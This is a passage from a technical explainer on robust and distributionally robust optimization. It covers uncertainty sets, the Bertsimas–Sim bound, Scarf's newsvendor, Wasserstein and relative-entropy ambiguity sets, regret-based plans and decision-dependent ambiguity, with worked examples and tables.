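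3. **Let the solver choose the multipliers.** Any valid multipliers prove that the plan is safe, so the solver can choose them together with the plan. It only has to keep the expected weight plus 2q + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ within 1,000 kg.

The new constraints are linear, so an ordinary solver can handle them. The multipliers prove that no input in the set can overload the truck, much as those in a certificate of optimality prove that a solution is optimal.

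The same steps work for an uncertain objective. The planner adds a variable for the guaranteed profit, maximizes it, and requires the profit to be at least that high for every input in the set.

For sets without a convenient reformulation, Gorissen and colleagues recommend a loop that starts with a plan for the nominal inputs. The planner searches the set for an input that breaks the current plan, adds it to the problem and solves again. The loop stops when no input in the set breaks the plan, often after a few rounds.

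### Three uncertainty sets

Suppose a constraint has n uncertain coefficients, and let eⱼ be the most that an error in coefficient j can add to the total. In the truck example, the four values are 40, 30, 20 and 10. The shape of the uncertainty set determines how much margin the plan must leave for errors. The last column shows this margin for 100 coefficients when each eⱼ is 1 and the chance of violation must be at most 1%.

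| Set | Margin | Robust counterpart of a linear problem | Limit on the chance of violation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Sum of all eⱼ | Linear | 0 | 100 |
| Ellipsoid | Ω√(sum of eⱼ²) | Conic quadratic | exp(−Ω²/2) | 30.3 |
| Budgeted | Sum of the Γ largest eⱼ | Linear | exp(−Γ²/2n) | 30.3 |

The box goes back to A. L. Soyster, who in 1973 proposed protecting a plan against every coefficient being at its worst at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call Soyster's version extremely conservative and prefer ellipsoids, which leave out those combinations. The planner controls the size of the ellipsoid with the parameter Ω. The resulting problem contains a square root, which solvers can handle at large scale, but it becomes harder to handle when some decisions must be whole numbers.

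*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) introduced the budgeted set to keep the problem linear. The planner picks a number Γ, and the plan must hold when any Γ of the coefficients take their worst values. Setting Γ to 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting it to n, the number of coefficients, gives the box set.

The budgeted set can require a larger margin than the ellipsoid when the terms are unequal. If 30 of the 100 values of eⱼ are 1 and the rest are 0, the budgeted margin is 30 and the ellipsoid's is about 17. If a single term dominates, the ellipsoid's margin is about three times the largest error that can occur. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski avoid this excess by using only the part of the ellipsoid inside the box.

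Ben-Tal and colleagues compare the sets on a portfolio of 199 risky assets and a bank deposit that pays 5%. With the box, the robust plan puts all the money in the bank. If the investor accepts a 0.5% risk of missing the profit target, the target can be 10.1% with the budgeted set and 12.0% with the ellipsoid cut off by the box. In a simulation, the actual risk was less than a tenth of the permitted risk for the ellipsoid and less than a fiftieth for the budgeted set, so both plans were still more conservative than necessary.

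### Where the Bertsimas–Sim bound comes from

Let ηⱼ be the error in coefficient j as a fraction of its maximum, with a plus sign if the error is unfavourable. Each ηⱼ is then between −1 and 1. Number the coefficients so that e₁ is the largest, and let Γ be a whole number. The constraint can fail only if

η₁e₁ + … + ηₙeₙ > e₁ + … + e_Γ.

Now move the first Γ terms on the left to the right-hand side, where they become (1 − ηⱼ)eⱼ. None of these is negative, so replacing each eⱼ there with the smaller e_Γ can only lower the right-hand side. Dividing by e_Γ and rearranging gives

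γ₁η₁ + … + γₙηₙ > Γ,

where γⱼ is 1 for the first Γ coefficients and eⱼ/e_Γ, which is at most 1, for the others.

The rest of the proof uses exponentials, like the earlier bound on expected disappointment. For any positive θ, the chance that this sum exceeds Γ is at most the average of exp(θ × sum), divided by exp(θΓ). If the errors are independent, that average is the product of n separate averages. If they are also symmetric around zero, each of those is at most exp(θ²/2). The chance of violation is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ), and choosing θ = Γ/n gives

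chance of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

With 100 uncertain coefficients, guarding against any 31 of them being at their worst keeps the chance of violating the constraint to at most 0.8%. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, which lowers the number needed for a 1% chance to 24.3. For the same 1% chance, a planner has to guard against all of 5 coefficients, 82% of 10, 17% of 200 and only about 5% of 2,000. The share falls because more of the errors cancel out when there are more coefficients.

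The bound applies to one constraint. With 50 such constraints, the chance that at least one fails could be 50 times as high. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the planner can limit each constraint's chance of failure to 0.02%, which under the simple bound means raising Γ from 31 to 42.

**The errors must average zero.** Ben-Tal and colleagues prove the same bound without assuming symmetry, as long as the errors are independent, bounded and zero on average. That average must be zero over the possible true values given the planner's estimates. They point out that planners rarely know how the truth varies around an estimate, though they may know how estimates vary around the truth.

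Unbiased estimates aren't enough, because a solver tends to choose options whose estimates are too favourable. Suppose 100 errors with equal effects are each at one extreme or the other, Γ is 31, and the plan has no further slack. The constraint fails about 0.1% of the time if each error has a 50% chance of being unfavourable, but about 13% of the time if that chance is 60%. A planner can reduce this problem by shrinking the estimates before building the uncertainty set around them.

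### What protection costs

Protecting the NETLIB plans against errors of 0.1% made them only slightly worse. Bertsimas and Sim tested larger errors on a problem of choosing cargo from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit, where each item's weight could be off by 10%. Full protection against overloading reduced the cargo's value by 5.5%, but allowing at most a 0.57% chance of overloading cut that loss to 1.54%.

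They also built portfolios from 150 imaginary stocks. The stocks' returns were independent, and stocks with higher expected returns were riskier. The table shows how the portfolios did in 10,000 simulations.

| Γ | Expected return | Lowest simulated return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | −8.9% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 17.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 16.8% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| 45 | 15.0% | 12.7% | 2.4% |

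A moderate amount of protection removed most of the risk. The last increase in the protection budget, from 20 to 45, lowered expected return by 1.8 percentage points and made the portfolio more volatile. At 45, the robust plan puts all the money into the safest stock, because diversification helps only if some stocks do well while others do badly, and a nearly full budget allows almost all of them to do badly together.

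Protection worsens the objective more when each constraint has few uncertain coefficients, because their errors cancel less. In PILOT4, the NETLIB problem with the worst violations, no constraint has more than 29 uncertain coefficients. Bertsimas and Sim assumed errors of up to 2% in these coefficients. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%, and accepting a 16% chance of violation only reduced this to 6.5%.

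Equality constraints with uncertain coefficients can restrict a robust plan even more, since a fixed plan can rarely satisfy an exact equation for many different inputs. Gorissen and colleagues give the example of ax ≤ 1, where a can be anywhere from 1 to 3, so the robust limit on x is 1/3. In ordinary optimization, the planner can rewrite the constraint as ax + s = 1, where s ≥ 0 is the unused amount, without changing the result. In the robust version, a fixed s has to satisfy the equation for every a, which forces x to be 0.

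Critics also say that planning for the worst case is generally too cautious. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, reply that robust plans are often close to those from methods that use the full probability distribution. Using ten assets and 300 months of returns, they compared robust portfolios with portfolios optimized by an exact probabilistic method. When the historical distribution was exactly right, the exact method lowered the chance of a loss by at most 2 to 3 percentage points compared with the better robust portfolios. The portfolios from the budgeted set, however, looked too cautious.

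They then multiplied each return by a random number between 0.99 and 1.01. This raised the exact portfolios' chance of a loss by as much as 5 to 6 percentage points, while the budgeted portfolios' results hardly changed. With errors of up to 2%, at least one robust method always beat the exact one. This was a single random trial, though Bertsimas and colleagues describe its results as typical. Solving 8 exact problems took about 5 hours, while solving 600 robust ones took under 10 minutes.

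### Is the uncertainty set arbitrary?

The guarantee depends on how far someone decides the inputs can vary, such as whether the content of a raw material stays within 2% or 3% of its nominal value. Ben-Tal and colleagues agree that people who know the application should make this choice. They compare it to bridge design, where engineers make parts 30% to 50% thicker than the calculations require. For extra safety, a planner can likewise enlarge the set of inputs the plan must withstand. Another of their methods limits how badly a constraint can fail when inputs fall outside the set, in proportion to how far outside they are.

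The set can protect a plan even when it doesn't contain the true inputs. If each of 100 coefficients is always off by its maximum, either high or low, the true inputs are never in the budgeted set with Γ = 31, because that set allows only 31 full errors. The constraint still holds at least 99% of the time if the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, because many of them cancel.

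Gorissen and colleagues warn that planners make their uncertainty sets too large when they overlook that a constraint can hold even if the true inputs fall outside the set. Suppose a constraint has ten independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. A ball that contains the true inputs 95% of the time has a radius of 4.28 standard deviations. But a radius of 1.645 is enough to make the constraint hold 95% of the time, so the larger ball requires a margin 2.6 times as large as necessary.

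Data can also guide the choice of uncertainty set. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (2023) presents a method that searches for sets whose robust plans satisfy the constraints and perform well in both average and worst cases. A planner who compares many sets this way is again picking the option that looks best on the available data, and so needs held-out data to evaluate it.

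### Errors with a common cause

The exponential bound can fail badly if the errors aren't independent. Suppose the same faulty scale weighed all 100 items in a shipment, and each item could be up to 1 kg heavier or lighter than recorded. With Γ = 31, the plan leaves a margin of 31 kg. If the scale is off by the full 1 kg on every item, the shipment is 100 kg heavier or lighter than recorded. If both directions are equally likely, a plan with no other slack then fails half the time.

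Bertsimas and Sim handle this by modelling the sources of error instead of the individual coefficients. If source k changes coefficient j by up to gₖⱼ, its largest effect on a plan x is the absolute value of

gₖ₁x₁ + … + gₖₙxₙ.

The margin is then the sum of the Γ largest of these effects, and n in the bound becomes the number of independent sources. The faulty scale is one source with an effect of 100 kg, so the plan has to leave 100 kg free. With five sources, the plan has to guard against all five to keep the chance of violation below 1%.

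This model can also allow a smaller safety margin. If higher oil prices hurt one investment and help another, the two effects partly cancel in a portfolio that holds both. But the planner has to know which errors share a cause.

### When a plan is only good in the worst case

Suppose a shop can stock one of two products. In bad weather, either would earn $500. In good weather, the first would still earn $500 but the second would earn $2,000. Both guarantee at least $500, so a robust solver may pick either one.

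In *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2014), Iancu and Trichakis showed that standard robust optimization can return plans like the first product. They call a robust plan Pareto optimal if no other plan does at least as well for every input in the set and better for at least one.

Iancu and Trichakis propose solving a second problem that maximizes the result for one ordinary input, such as the nominal one, while keeping the guarantee at its best possible level. If that input lies in the interior of the uncertainty set, the new plan is Pareto optimal. The second problem is about as hard to solve as the first. They tested the method on portfolios, inventories and project schedules, and found that it could improve results significantly.

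The method can improve ordinary results only when several plans share the best guarantee. Because it never lowers that guarantee, it won't find a plan that guarantees $490 but usually earns $5,000. A planner who would prefer that plan has to choose a smaller uncertainty set or give ordinary results some weight in the objective.

### Decisions that can wait

The basic method fixes every decision in advance, which can make a manageable problem impossible. A small example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski has two decisions, x₁ and x₂, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. They must also satisfy

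ax₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + (2 − a)x₂ ≥ 1,

where a is between 0.5 and 1.5. If a is at least 1, the planner can set x₁ to 1, and otherwise x₂ to 1. So there is a solution for every a, but no fixed plan works for all of them, because a = 0.5 requires x₁ = 0 and a = 1.5 requires x₂ = 0.

Adjustable robust optimization lets later decisions depend on inputs the planner has learned by the time those decisions are made. Suppose a shop must meet demand of between 80 and 120 units a month and orders stock at the start of each month. A fixed plan for a year has to order 120 units every month. If demand is always 80, the shop ends the year with 480 unsold units. With an adjustable plan, the shop orders 120 units in the first month and then replaces whatever it sold the month before. It always meets demand and never has more than 40 units left over.

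Finding the best rule is usually too hard, because a rule could be any function of the observed inputs. Planners therefore often consider only affine rules, in which each later decision is a constant plus a weighted sum of those inputs. The solver chooses the constants and weights. The shop's rule is affine, with a constant of 0 and a weight of 1 on last month's demand. If the coefficients of the later decisions are certain, the same duality steps turn the search for the best affine rule into a problem that solvers can handle. According to Gorissen and colleagues, affine rules are optimal or nearly so in many practical cases, including inventory management.

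Affine rules don't suit decisions that must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to hire. For these, the planner can divide the uncertainty set into pieces and choose a separate decision for each one. More pieces allow more flexibility but make the problem larger.

Adjustable plans can also perform worse than they need to when conditions aren't at their worst. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) extends the Pareto idea to these plans. In its example of choosing where to build facilities, the improved plans did significantly better than ordinary adjustable ones outside the worst case.

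The shop could also solve its robust problem again each month with the latest stock and demand figures, and place only the next order, rather than follow the original rule to the end. Gorissen and colleagues report that re-solving can work better than an adjustable plan made at the start.

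## What if the probabilities themselves are uncertain?

Robust optimization treats every input in the uncertainty set alike, so a demand level that occurs once in ten years can affect a plan as much as one that occurs every week. But most planners know something about how likely different inputs are. A shop owner with sales records, for example, knows roughly which demand levels are common, even without trusting any exact probabilities.

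Distributionally robust optimization is designed for planners who know only part of the truth about the probabilities. The planner specifies a set of probability distributions that might be the true one, called an ambiguity set, and picks the plan with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. If the set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary optimization of the expected result. If it contains every distribution over some range of inputs, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst input, and the method becomes robust optimization.

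As in robust optimization, the guarantee covers every plan at once. If the true distribution is in the ambiguity set, the plan with the best forecast will therefore perform at least as well as forecast on average.

### Ordering stock with only a mean and a variance

Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering this approach in a 1958 study of the newsvendor problem. A shop has to order stock before it knows demand, and whatever it doesn't sell is worthless. Suppose each unit costs $1 and sells for $5, so an extra unit earns $4 if it sells and loses $1 if it doesn't. The shop should order enough to meet all demand with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, called the critical ratio. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, that is about 125 units.

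Now suppose the shop knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand but not the shape of the distribution. If it orders q units and demand is D, the unsold stock is half the sum of |q − D| and q − D, or zero if demand exceeds the order. The average of |q − D| can't be larger than its root mean square, which is √(σ² + (q − μ)²). So

expected unsold stock ≤ ½ [√(σ² + (q − μ)²) + q − μ].

The shop earns $4 for each unit it orders, minus $5 for each unit left over. Putting the limit on unsold stock into that formula and choosing the best q gives, for a critical ratio β,

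q = μ + (σ/2) × [√(β/(1 − β)) − √((1 − β)/β)].

With β = 0.8, the bracket is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the robust order is 100 + 22.5 = 122.5 units. The guaranteed expected profit is $340. Expected profit is exactly $340 if demand is 85 with probability 80% and 160 with probability 20%, a distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30.

Protection is almost free here. If demand is in fact normal, the robust order earns about $357.80 on average, and the order of 125 earns about $358.00. The two orders differ more when the critical ratio is extreme:

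| Critical ratio | Best order if demand is normal | Scarf's robust order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 125.2 | 122.5 |
| 0.95 | 149.3 | 161.9 |
| 0.99 | 169.8 | 247.7 |

A robust order can therefore be larger than the ordinary one. At a critical ratio of 0.99, running out of stock costs far more than having some left over, and demand can peak much higher than it would under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. At ratios below about 0.08, no order guarantees a positive expected profit, so the robust order is zero.

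### Three kinds of ambiguity set

Scarf's set is a moment set, which contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, or with moments in a given range. It requires little information but makes poor use of additional data. Ten years of sales records might pin down the mean and variance almost exactly and show clearly that demand takes many values between 60 and 140. The set would still include a distribution in which demand is always either 85 or 160. Because of this, *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) notes that plans based on such partial information typically don't converge to the best plan, however much data the planner collects.

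The other two kinds of set contain all distributions within a certain distance of the observed data. The planner chooses the distance, called the radius, and can reduce it as data accumulates.

**Divergence balls** measure how much a distribution changes the probabilities of the observed outcomes. The best-known measure is relative entropy. If outcome i made up a fraction fᵢ of the observations and has probability pᵢ under another distribution, the relative entropy is

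f₁ ln(f₁/p₁) + f₂ ln(f₂/p₂) + …

Suppose 10% of a supplier's deliveries have arrived late. With a radius of 0.05, the ball includes distributions in which the chance of a late delivery is as high as about 22%, so a planner who wants to avoid late deliveries has to plan for 22%.

Relative entropy isn't symmetric, and many earlier methods swapped f and p. *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) points out that the swapped version rules out anything that hasn't happened yet, such as a late delivery when every past delivery was on time. The formula above, with a radius of 0.05, still allows up to a 4.9% chance of a late delivery.

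**Wasserstein balls** limit how far the outcomes themselves can move on average. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. Raising every day's demand by 5 units gives a distance of 5, and so does raising demand by 50 units on one day in ten.

The choice between Wasserstein distance and relative entropy matters when the future may differ from the past. Suppose demand used to be 80 or 120 with equal probability, and is now 90 or 130 with equal probability. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is 10. The relative entropy is infinite, because all the recorded demand levels now have probability zero. A planner who expects demand to shift by up to 10 units can include that shift in a Wasserstein ball, but not in a relative-entropy ball of any finite radius.

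### How a Wasserstein ball becomes a penalty

Finding the worst distribution looks difficult, since a ball contains infinitely many. For a type-1 Wasserstein ball, the answer is often simple. Suppose a plan's loss changes by at most L dollars when demand changes by one unit. If demand moves by ε units on average, the average loss can rise by at most Lε. When the loss is a convex function of demand and demand can take any value, the worst distribution reaches this limit, and

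worst-case average loss = average loss in the data + radius × steepest slope.

A distributionally robust plan then minimizes the average loss in the data plus a penalty on sensitivity to the inputs.

This penalty can reduce the extreme weights in the earlier portfolio of near-duplicate assets, where expected returns of 6% and 5% led to weights of 227% and −127%. If distance is the largest change in any asset's return, the steepest slope is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3.54 for this portfolio and 1 for an even split. With a radius of one percentage point, this portfolio's worst-case expected return is 7.27 − 3.54, or about 3.7%. The even split has a higher worst-case expected return, 5.5 − 1 = 4.5%, and is also less volatile. A penalty on large weights is a form of regularization, and Kuhn and colleagues note that many penalties in machine learning correspond to protecting against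 the worst case in some ambiguity set.

For the newsvendor, losing one unit of demand below the order costs $5 in revenue whether the order is 110 or 140, so every sensible order gets the same penalty and the penalty doesn't favor one over another. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) shows that the order stays the same over a large range of radii. Beyond that range, the order falls below the lowest observed demand or rises above the highest. The paper concludes that a type-1 ball may be a bad choice for this problem. The forecast does become more cautious, by $5 for each unit of radius.

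### Choosing what to be robust against

Gotoh and colleagues generalize the idea of a penalty by defining a plan's worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which its worst-case expected cost rises as the ambiguity set starts to grow from a single distribution. For small sets, the robust problem is approximately the ordinary problem plus a penalty on this sensitivity. They show that this sensitivity always measures some kind of spread in the plan's costs, and that the kind depends on the type of set.

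Two plans that both cost $90 on average show how much this matters. Plan A costs $100 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, while Plan B costs $80 nine times in ten and $180 otherwise.

| What the worst distribution may do | Penalty is proportional to | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move within a small relative-entropy ball | Standard deviation of cost | 30 | 30 |
| Shift a limited total amount of probability | Half the range of costs | 50 | 50 |
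| Raise each outcome's probability by a limited percentage | Average cost minus lowest cost | 90 | 10 |
| Replace a small share of cases with the worst outcome | Highest cost minus average cost | 10 | 90 |

A planner who fears a large bill should prefer plan A. But the set in the third row leads to plan B, because its worst distribution takes probability mostly from the cheapest outcome, which raises plan A's average cost more than plan B's. With a limit of 10%, plan A's worst-case average is $99 and plan B's is $91. If 10% of cases can instead become the worst outcome, plan A's is $91 and plan B's is $99.

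Gotoh and colleagues warn that a distributionally robust plan can be less robust than the nominal plan when the planner measures robustness differently. They recommend choosing the set of distributions according to the kind of spread that would do the most harm.

### Choosing the radius

A common approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. As with uncertainty sets, though, a smaller ball is usually enough. Lam points this out for forecasts meant to hold 95% of the time.

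The smaller radius is easy to estimate for the newsvendor. If the shop orders 125 units and demand is normal, its daily profit has a standard deviation of about $125. With 100 days of records, the average profit has a standard error of $12.50. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors, or about $20.60, from the average gives a lower bound that the true expected profit will exceed about 95% of the time. Each unit of Wasserstein radius lowers the forecast by $5, so a radius of about 4.1 units is enough. A relative-entropy ball of radius r lowers the forecast by about √(2r) standard deviations, so the equivalent radius is about 0.0135. This calculation ignores the small extra bias from using the same data to choose the order.

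Gotoh and colleagues object to such confidence levels because a planner picks them without looking at the data or the objective. There is no reason a 95% ball should lead to good decisions. The planner could instead choose the radius by cross-validation, but this measures only average cost.

They themselves suggest solving the problem for many radii and plotting each plan's average cost against its sensitivity, so the planner can see how much each reduction in sensitivity costs. If protection is expensive at every radius, it may be better to change the problem. For example, a supplier might agree to refund $0.80 for each unsold unit. Losing a unit of demand would then cost the shop $4.20 instead of $5, which reduces the plan's sensitivity without changing the order.

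### The least cautious honest forecast

At a fixed confidence level of 95%, one forecast in twenty is too optimistic, however much data the planner has. Van Parys and colleagues set a stricter requirement on the probability that a plan's true expected cost exceeds its forecast, which they call out-of-sample disappointment. (Postdecision disappointment, by contrast, is an amount of money.) As the number of observations T grows, this probability must fall at least as fast as e^(−rT), apart from less important factors, whatever the true distribution is, with the rate r set by the planner.

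Empirical optimization underestimates costs too often. Even for a single plan fixed in advance, the average cost in the data is about as likely to be below the true expected cost as above it, and more data doesn't change that. A forecast therefore needs a safety margin, and Van Parys and colleagues looked for the method that adds the smallest one.

They prove that the best forecast is the worst-case expected cost over a relative-entropy ball of radius r around the observed frequencies. They compared all forecasts that depend continuously on those frequencies and didn't require the method to involve a worst case at all. The proof has two parts:

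1. **The ball is large enough.** If a plan's true cost exceeds its forecast, the true distribution must lie outside the ball. The observed frequencies are then at a relative entropy of more than r from the truth. By Sanov's theorem, a standard result about rare events, the probability of such unusual data falls at a rate of at least r.
2. **No method can be less cautious.** Suppose another method gives a lower forecast for some plan and some set of observed frequencies. Some distribution less than r away from those frequencies then gives the plan a true cost above that forecast. If this distribution is the true one, frequencies close to the observed ones turn up with a probability that falls more slowly than e^(−rT), and each time they do, the forecast is too low. So the other method breaks the requirement.

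The same holds when the planner uses the forecasts to choose a plan. The first part of the proof covers all plans together, so it applies to whichever one the optimizer picks. The theorem assumes independent observations and a finite number of possible outcomes.

For any finite number of observations T and d possible outcomes, the probability of an underestimate is at most (T + 1)^d × e^(−rT). For the supplier with late deliveries, d is 2, and with r = 0.05 the planner needs 287 observations to bring this bound below 5%. With ten possible outcomes and the same r, the planner needs about 1,530.

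The requirement leads to costly plans because the radius r stays fixed as data accumulates. Even if 10% of a million recorded deliveries were late, the planner would still have to plan for 22%, to guard against an error whose probability is practically zero. A planner who accepts a fixed 5% risk can shrink r in proportion to 1/T, as in the newsvendor calculation.

### Why empirical optimization is hard to beat

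A method can forecast a plan's cost reliably without finding a plan that has a lower cost. Lam proves that when data is plentiful, distributionally robust methods can't improve on the plans from empirical optimization. The theorem applies to smooth problems with a fixed number of decisions, and to robust methods whose radius shrinks to zero as data accumulates.

The argument is easiest to follow with one decision. After n observations, empirical optimization misses the best decision by about Y/√n, where Y is normal with mean zero. A robust method moves the decision by a further amount, which the planner controls through the radius. Suppose this shift is s/√n. Near a smooth minimum with curvature H, missing by a distance e costs about ½He². So

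n × extra cost ≈ ½HY² + ½Hs² + HsY.

The first term is the extra loss from empirical optimization. The second is positive for any shift. The third averages zero because, for any size of error, Y is as likely to be positive as negative, so it only makes the result more variable. If the shift shrinks faster than 1/√n, the last two terms vanish and the two methods perform equally well. If it shrinks more slowly, the second term dominates and the robust plan is clearly worse.

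Lam shows that the same holds with many decisions and for most common forms of regularization. The extra cost of the robust plan second-order stochastically dominates that of the empirical plan. Anyone who prefers lower costs and dislikes risk will therefore do at least as well with the empirical plan, apart from differences that become negligible in large samples.

Suppose the shop that pays the square of its forecast error has 100 days of data, and demand has a variance of 100. Forecasting the average of past demand then costs 1 more, on average, than the best possible forecast. If demand has a long upper tail, using a divergence ball pushes the forecast upwards. A shift of half a unit raises the average extra cost from 1 to 1.25.

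This is compatible with the well-known result that ridge regression with the right penalty always lowers the expected error. Lam explains that, as data accumulate, the improvement shrinks much faster than the error. Suppose the shop pulls its forecast towards a guess that is 20 units off, by the ideal amount. With 10 days of data, this reduces the expected extra cost from 10 to 9.76. With 1,000 days, it reduces it from 0.1 to 0.099975. Shrinkage is valuable when estimates are noisy compared with real differences, as in the earlier Bayesian examples, whereas Lam's theorem concerns cases where the noise is comparatively small.

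Gotoh and colleagues agree that any improvement in average cost from a robust plan is likely to be small. They add that planners can always find a small improvement if they also consider optimistic plans, which optimize for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst. But optimistic plans are more sensitive to errors in the model, and robust plans are meant to reduce that sensitivity.

### How both theorems can be true

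Van Parys and colleagues judge a method by whether its forecasts are reliable, while Lam judges it by the actual cost of its plans. A method can do better on the first criterion without doing better on the second. In the newsvendor problem with a type-1 Wasserstein ball, a radius of 4.1 units makes the shop's forecast reliable but leaves its order, and therefore its actual cost, unchanged.

The two theorems also make different assumptions about the radius. Van Parys and colleagues keep it fixed, so their plan generally doesn't converge to the best one, while Lam lets the radius shrink to zero.

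Lam considers the true cost the most direct way to compare plans, but accepts that a reliable upper limit on cost is useful when the stakes are high. A planner with plenty of data can have both by choosing the plan with empirical optimization and budgeting for its worst-case cost over an ambiguity set. This works because the worst-case cost is a reliable limit for any plan, including one the robust method wouldn't have chosen.

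### Where Lam's conditions fail

The theorem doesn't cover many real problems. Data may be scarce, and for some inventory problems a method called operational statistics beats empirical optimization at every sample size. How much data is enough also depends on the number of decisions, as the earlier comparison with equal-weight portfolios showed. When only a few of many inputs matter, suitable penalties can help considerably, and some Wasserstein balls produce such penalties.

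Problems that aren't smooth are another exception. In these, the shortfall of empirical optimization from the true optimum may shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so a hundred times as much data reduces it only by a factor of ten. Lam cites examples in which a divergence ball restores the 1/n rate. The theorem also doesn't cover linear problems like the drug company's, because they have no curvature.

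A company that solves many small problems at once can also do better than empirical optimization by pooling data across them, much as hierarchical Bayes does.

Perhaps the most important condition is that the data must come from the distribution the plan will face. If customers' habits change next year, an empirical plan converges to the best plan for last year. The theorem then gives no reason to avoid a robust plan. But the planner can't calculate the right radius from past data, because it depends on how much the world might change, which the planner has to judge.

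### Minimizing regret instead of the worst case

Even when the distribution may change, planning for the worst one can sacrifice a lot for little protection. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) gives the example of a newsvendor who buys papers for $0.10 and sells them for $2. An unsold paper costs $0.10 and a missed sale costs $1.90, so ordering too few is the worse mistake. But the worst distribution for profit has low demand, so planning for it means ordering fewer papers.

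They propose choosing the plan whose largest regret across the distributions in the set is smallest. Regret is how much less expected profit a plan earns than the best plan for a given distribution. They tested this with 1,000 observations from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Their ambiguity set was a type-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 10, which uses the root mean square distance instead of the average. Unlike the type-1 ball, it changes the newsvendor's order.

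| Method | Order | Lowest expected profit in the set | Highest expected profit in the set | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical optimization | 116.60 | $167.36 | $206.07 | $6.04 |
| Distributionally robust | 111.54 | $167.57 | $204.53 | $8.79 |
| Regret-based | 125.48 | $166.55 | $206.39 | $3.07 |

Compared with empirical optimization, the ordinary robust plan raised the guaranteed profit by only $0.21 and increased the largest regret by $2.75. The regret-based plan guaranteed $1.02 less profit than the robust plan but cut the largest regret by almost two thirds. As the radius grew, the robust order fell and the regret-based order rose. When papers are expensive and the margin is small, the regret-based order can fall too.

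Often, though, the regret-based plan is the same as the empirical one. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that if the problem is smooth and has a single best plan, the regret-based plan stays very close to the empirical one when the radius is small. If the loss is quadratic, as it is for the shop that pays the square of its forecast error, the two plans are identical for every radius of a type-2 ball. These results agree well with Lam's theorem, although they concern changes in the distribution rather than sampling noise.

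Regret-based plans differ most when losses have kinks or the radius is large, but they are also hard to compute in those cases. For losses made up of several linear pieces, even calculating the largest regret of a given plan is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The ordinary robust problem stays manageable for the same losses. The single-product newsvendor problem is an exception, with a fast algorithm for the regret-based plan. For harder problems, Fiechtner and Blanchet offer an approximation that stayed close to the exact answer wherever they could calculate both.

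A planner who minimizes regret can promise that no other plan would have done better by more than $3.07. That isn't a forecast of profit, so the shop still needs the $166.55 figure for its budget.

### When the plan changes the probabilities

All these methods assume that the planner's choices don't affect the true distribution. That assumption fails when a shop sets its own prices. Suppose average demand is 100 customers at a price of $5 and falls by 15 for every extra dollar, and the shop can charge up to $8. If its ambiguity set allows average demand to be anywhere from 90 to 110 regardless of price, the robust plan is to charge $8, which appears to guarantee average revenue of at least $720. But raising the price to $8 cuts average demand to 55, which moves the true distribution out of the set. Average revenue would then be $440, less than the $500 the shop earned at $5.

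A decision-dependent ambiguity set changes with the plan. If the shop allows demand to differ by 10% from the level expected at each price, the robust price is about $5.83. At that price, the guaranteed revenue is $459 and the true average is $510.

In *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026) compared the two kinds of ambiguity set on larger problems. Both kinds limited the mean and variability of demand, but only one let these limits depend on prices. In one test, a shop chose prices and stock for three products, and raising one product's price shifted some demand to the others. They drew 25 training sets of 100 demand scenarios each, computed plans with both kinds, and tested the plans on new data.

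Plans from the ordinary sets cost more than forecast on average, so distributional robustness didn't remove postdecision disappointment. The decision-dependent sets reduced it by up to 65% but didn't eliminate it. One likely reason is that both kinds of set could change only the probabilities of the 100 training scenarios, while real demand could take other values. The true distribution was therefore never in either kind of set, so the guarantee didn't apply.

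The decision-dependent plans also had true costs that were lower by up to 11% on average for this problem and up to 7% for a problem of choosing where to build facilities. The advantage was larger when prices had a stronger effect on average demand, but their effect on the variability of demand made little difference.

The test data followed the same formula linking prices to demand as the decision-dependent sets, so these results show the method under favourable conditions. A real shop has to estimate that link, often from records in which prices hardly changed.

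The better plans also took longer to compute. For medium and large versions of the pricing problem, the decision-dependent method took 2 to 25 times as long as the ordinary method. With three products and 5,000 scenarios, it averaged more than 20 minutes, while the ordinary method averaged under a minute in every case. A standard solver applied directly to those largest decision-dependent problems didn't finish any within an hour.

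## What if nobody can bound the errors?

For an untested technology or a new kind of plan, nobody may be able to justify the limits on error that robust and distributionally robust plans rely on. A Bayesian discount may not help either, because the right discount for an extreme estimate depends on how often extreme errors occur, and planners have usually seen very few of them.

### When a very high estimate means little

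The earlier model of skilled and unskilled firms showed that a very high estimate can be weak evidence when huge errors are common. A search for ever higher estimates can then find ever worse plans. Suppose half of all plans are worth 10 and half are worth nothing. The errors don't depend on the plans' values and are equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that an error is larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. A planner keeps only the plans whose estimates exceed some threshold:

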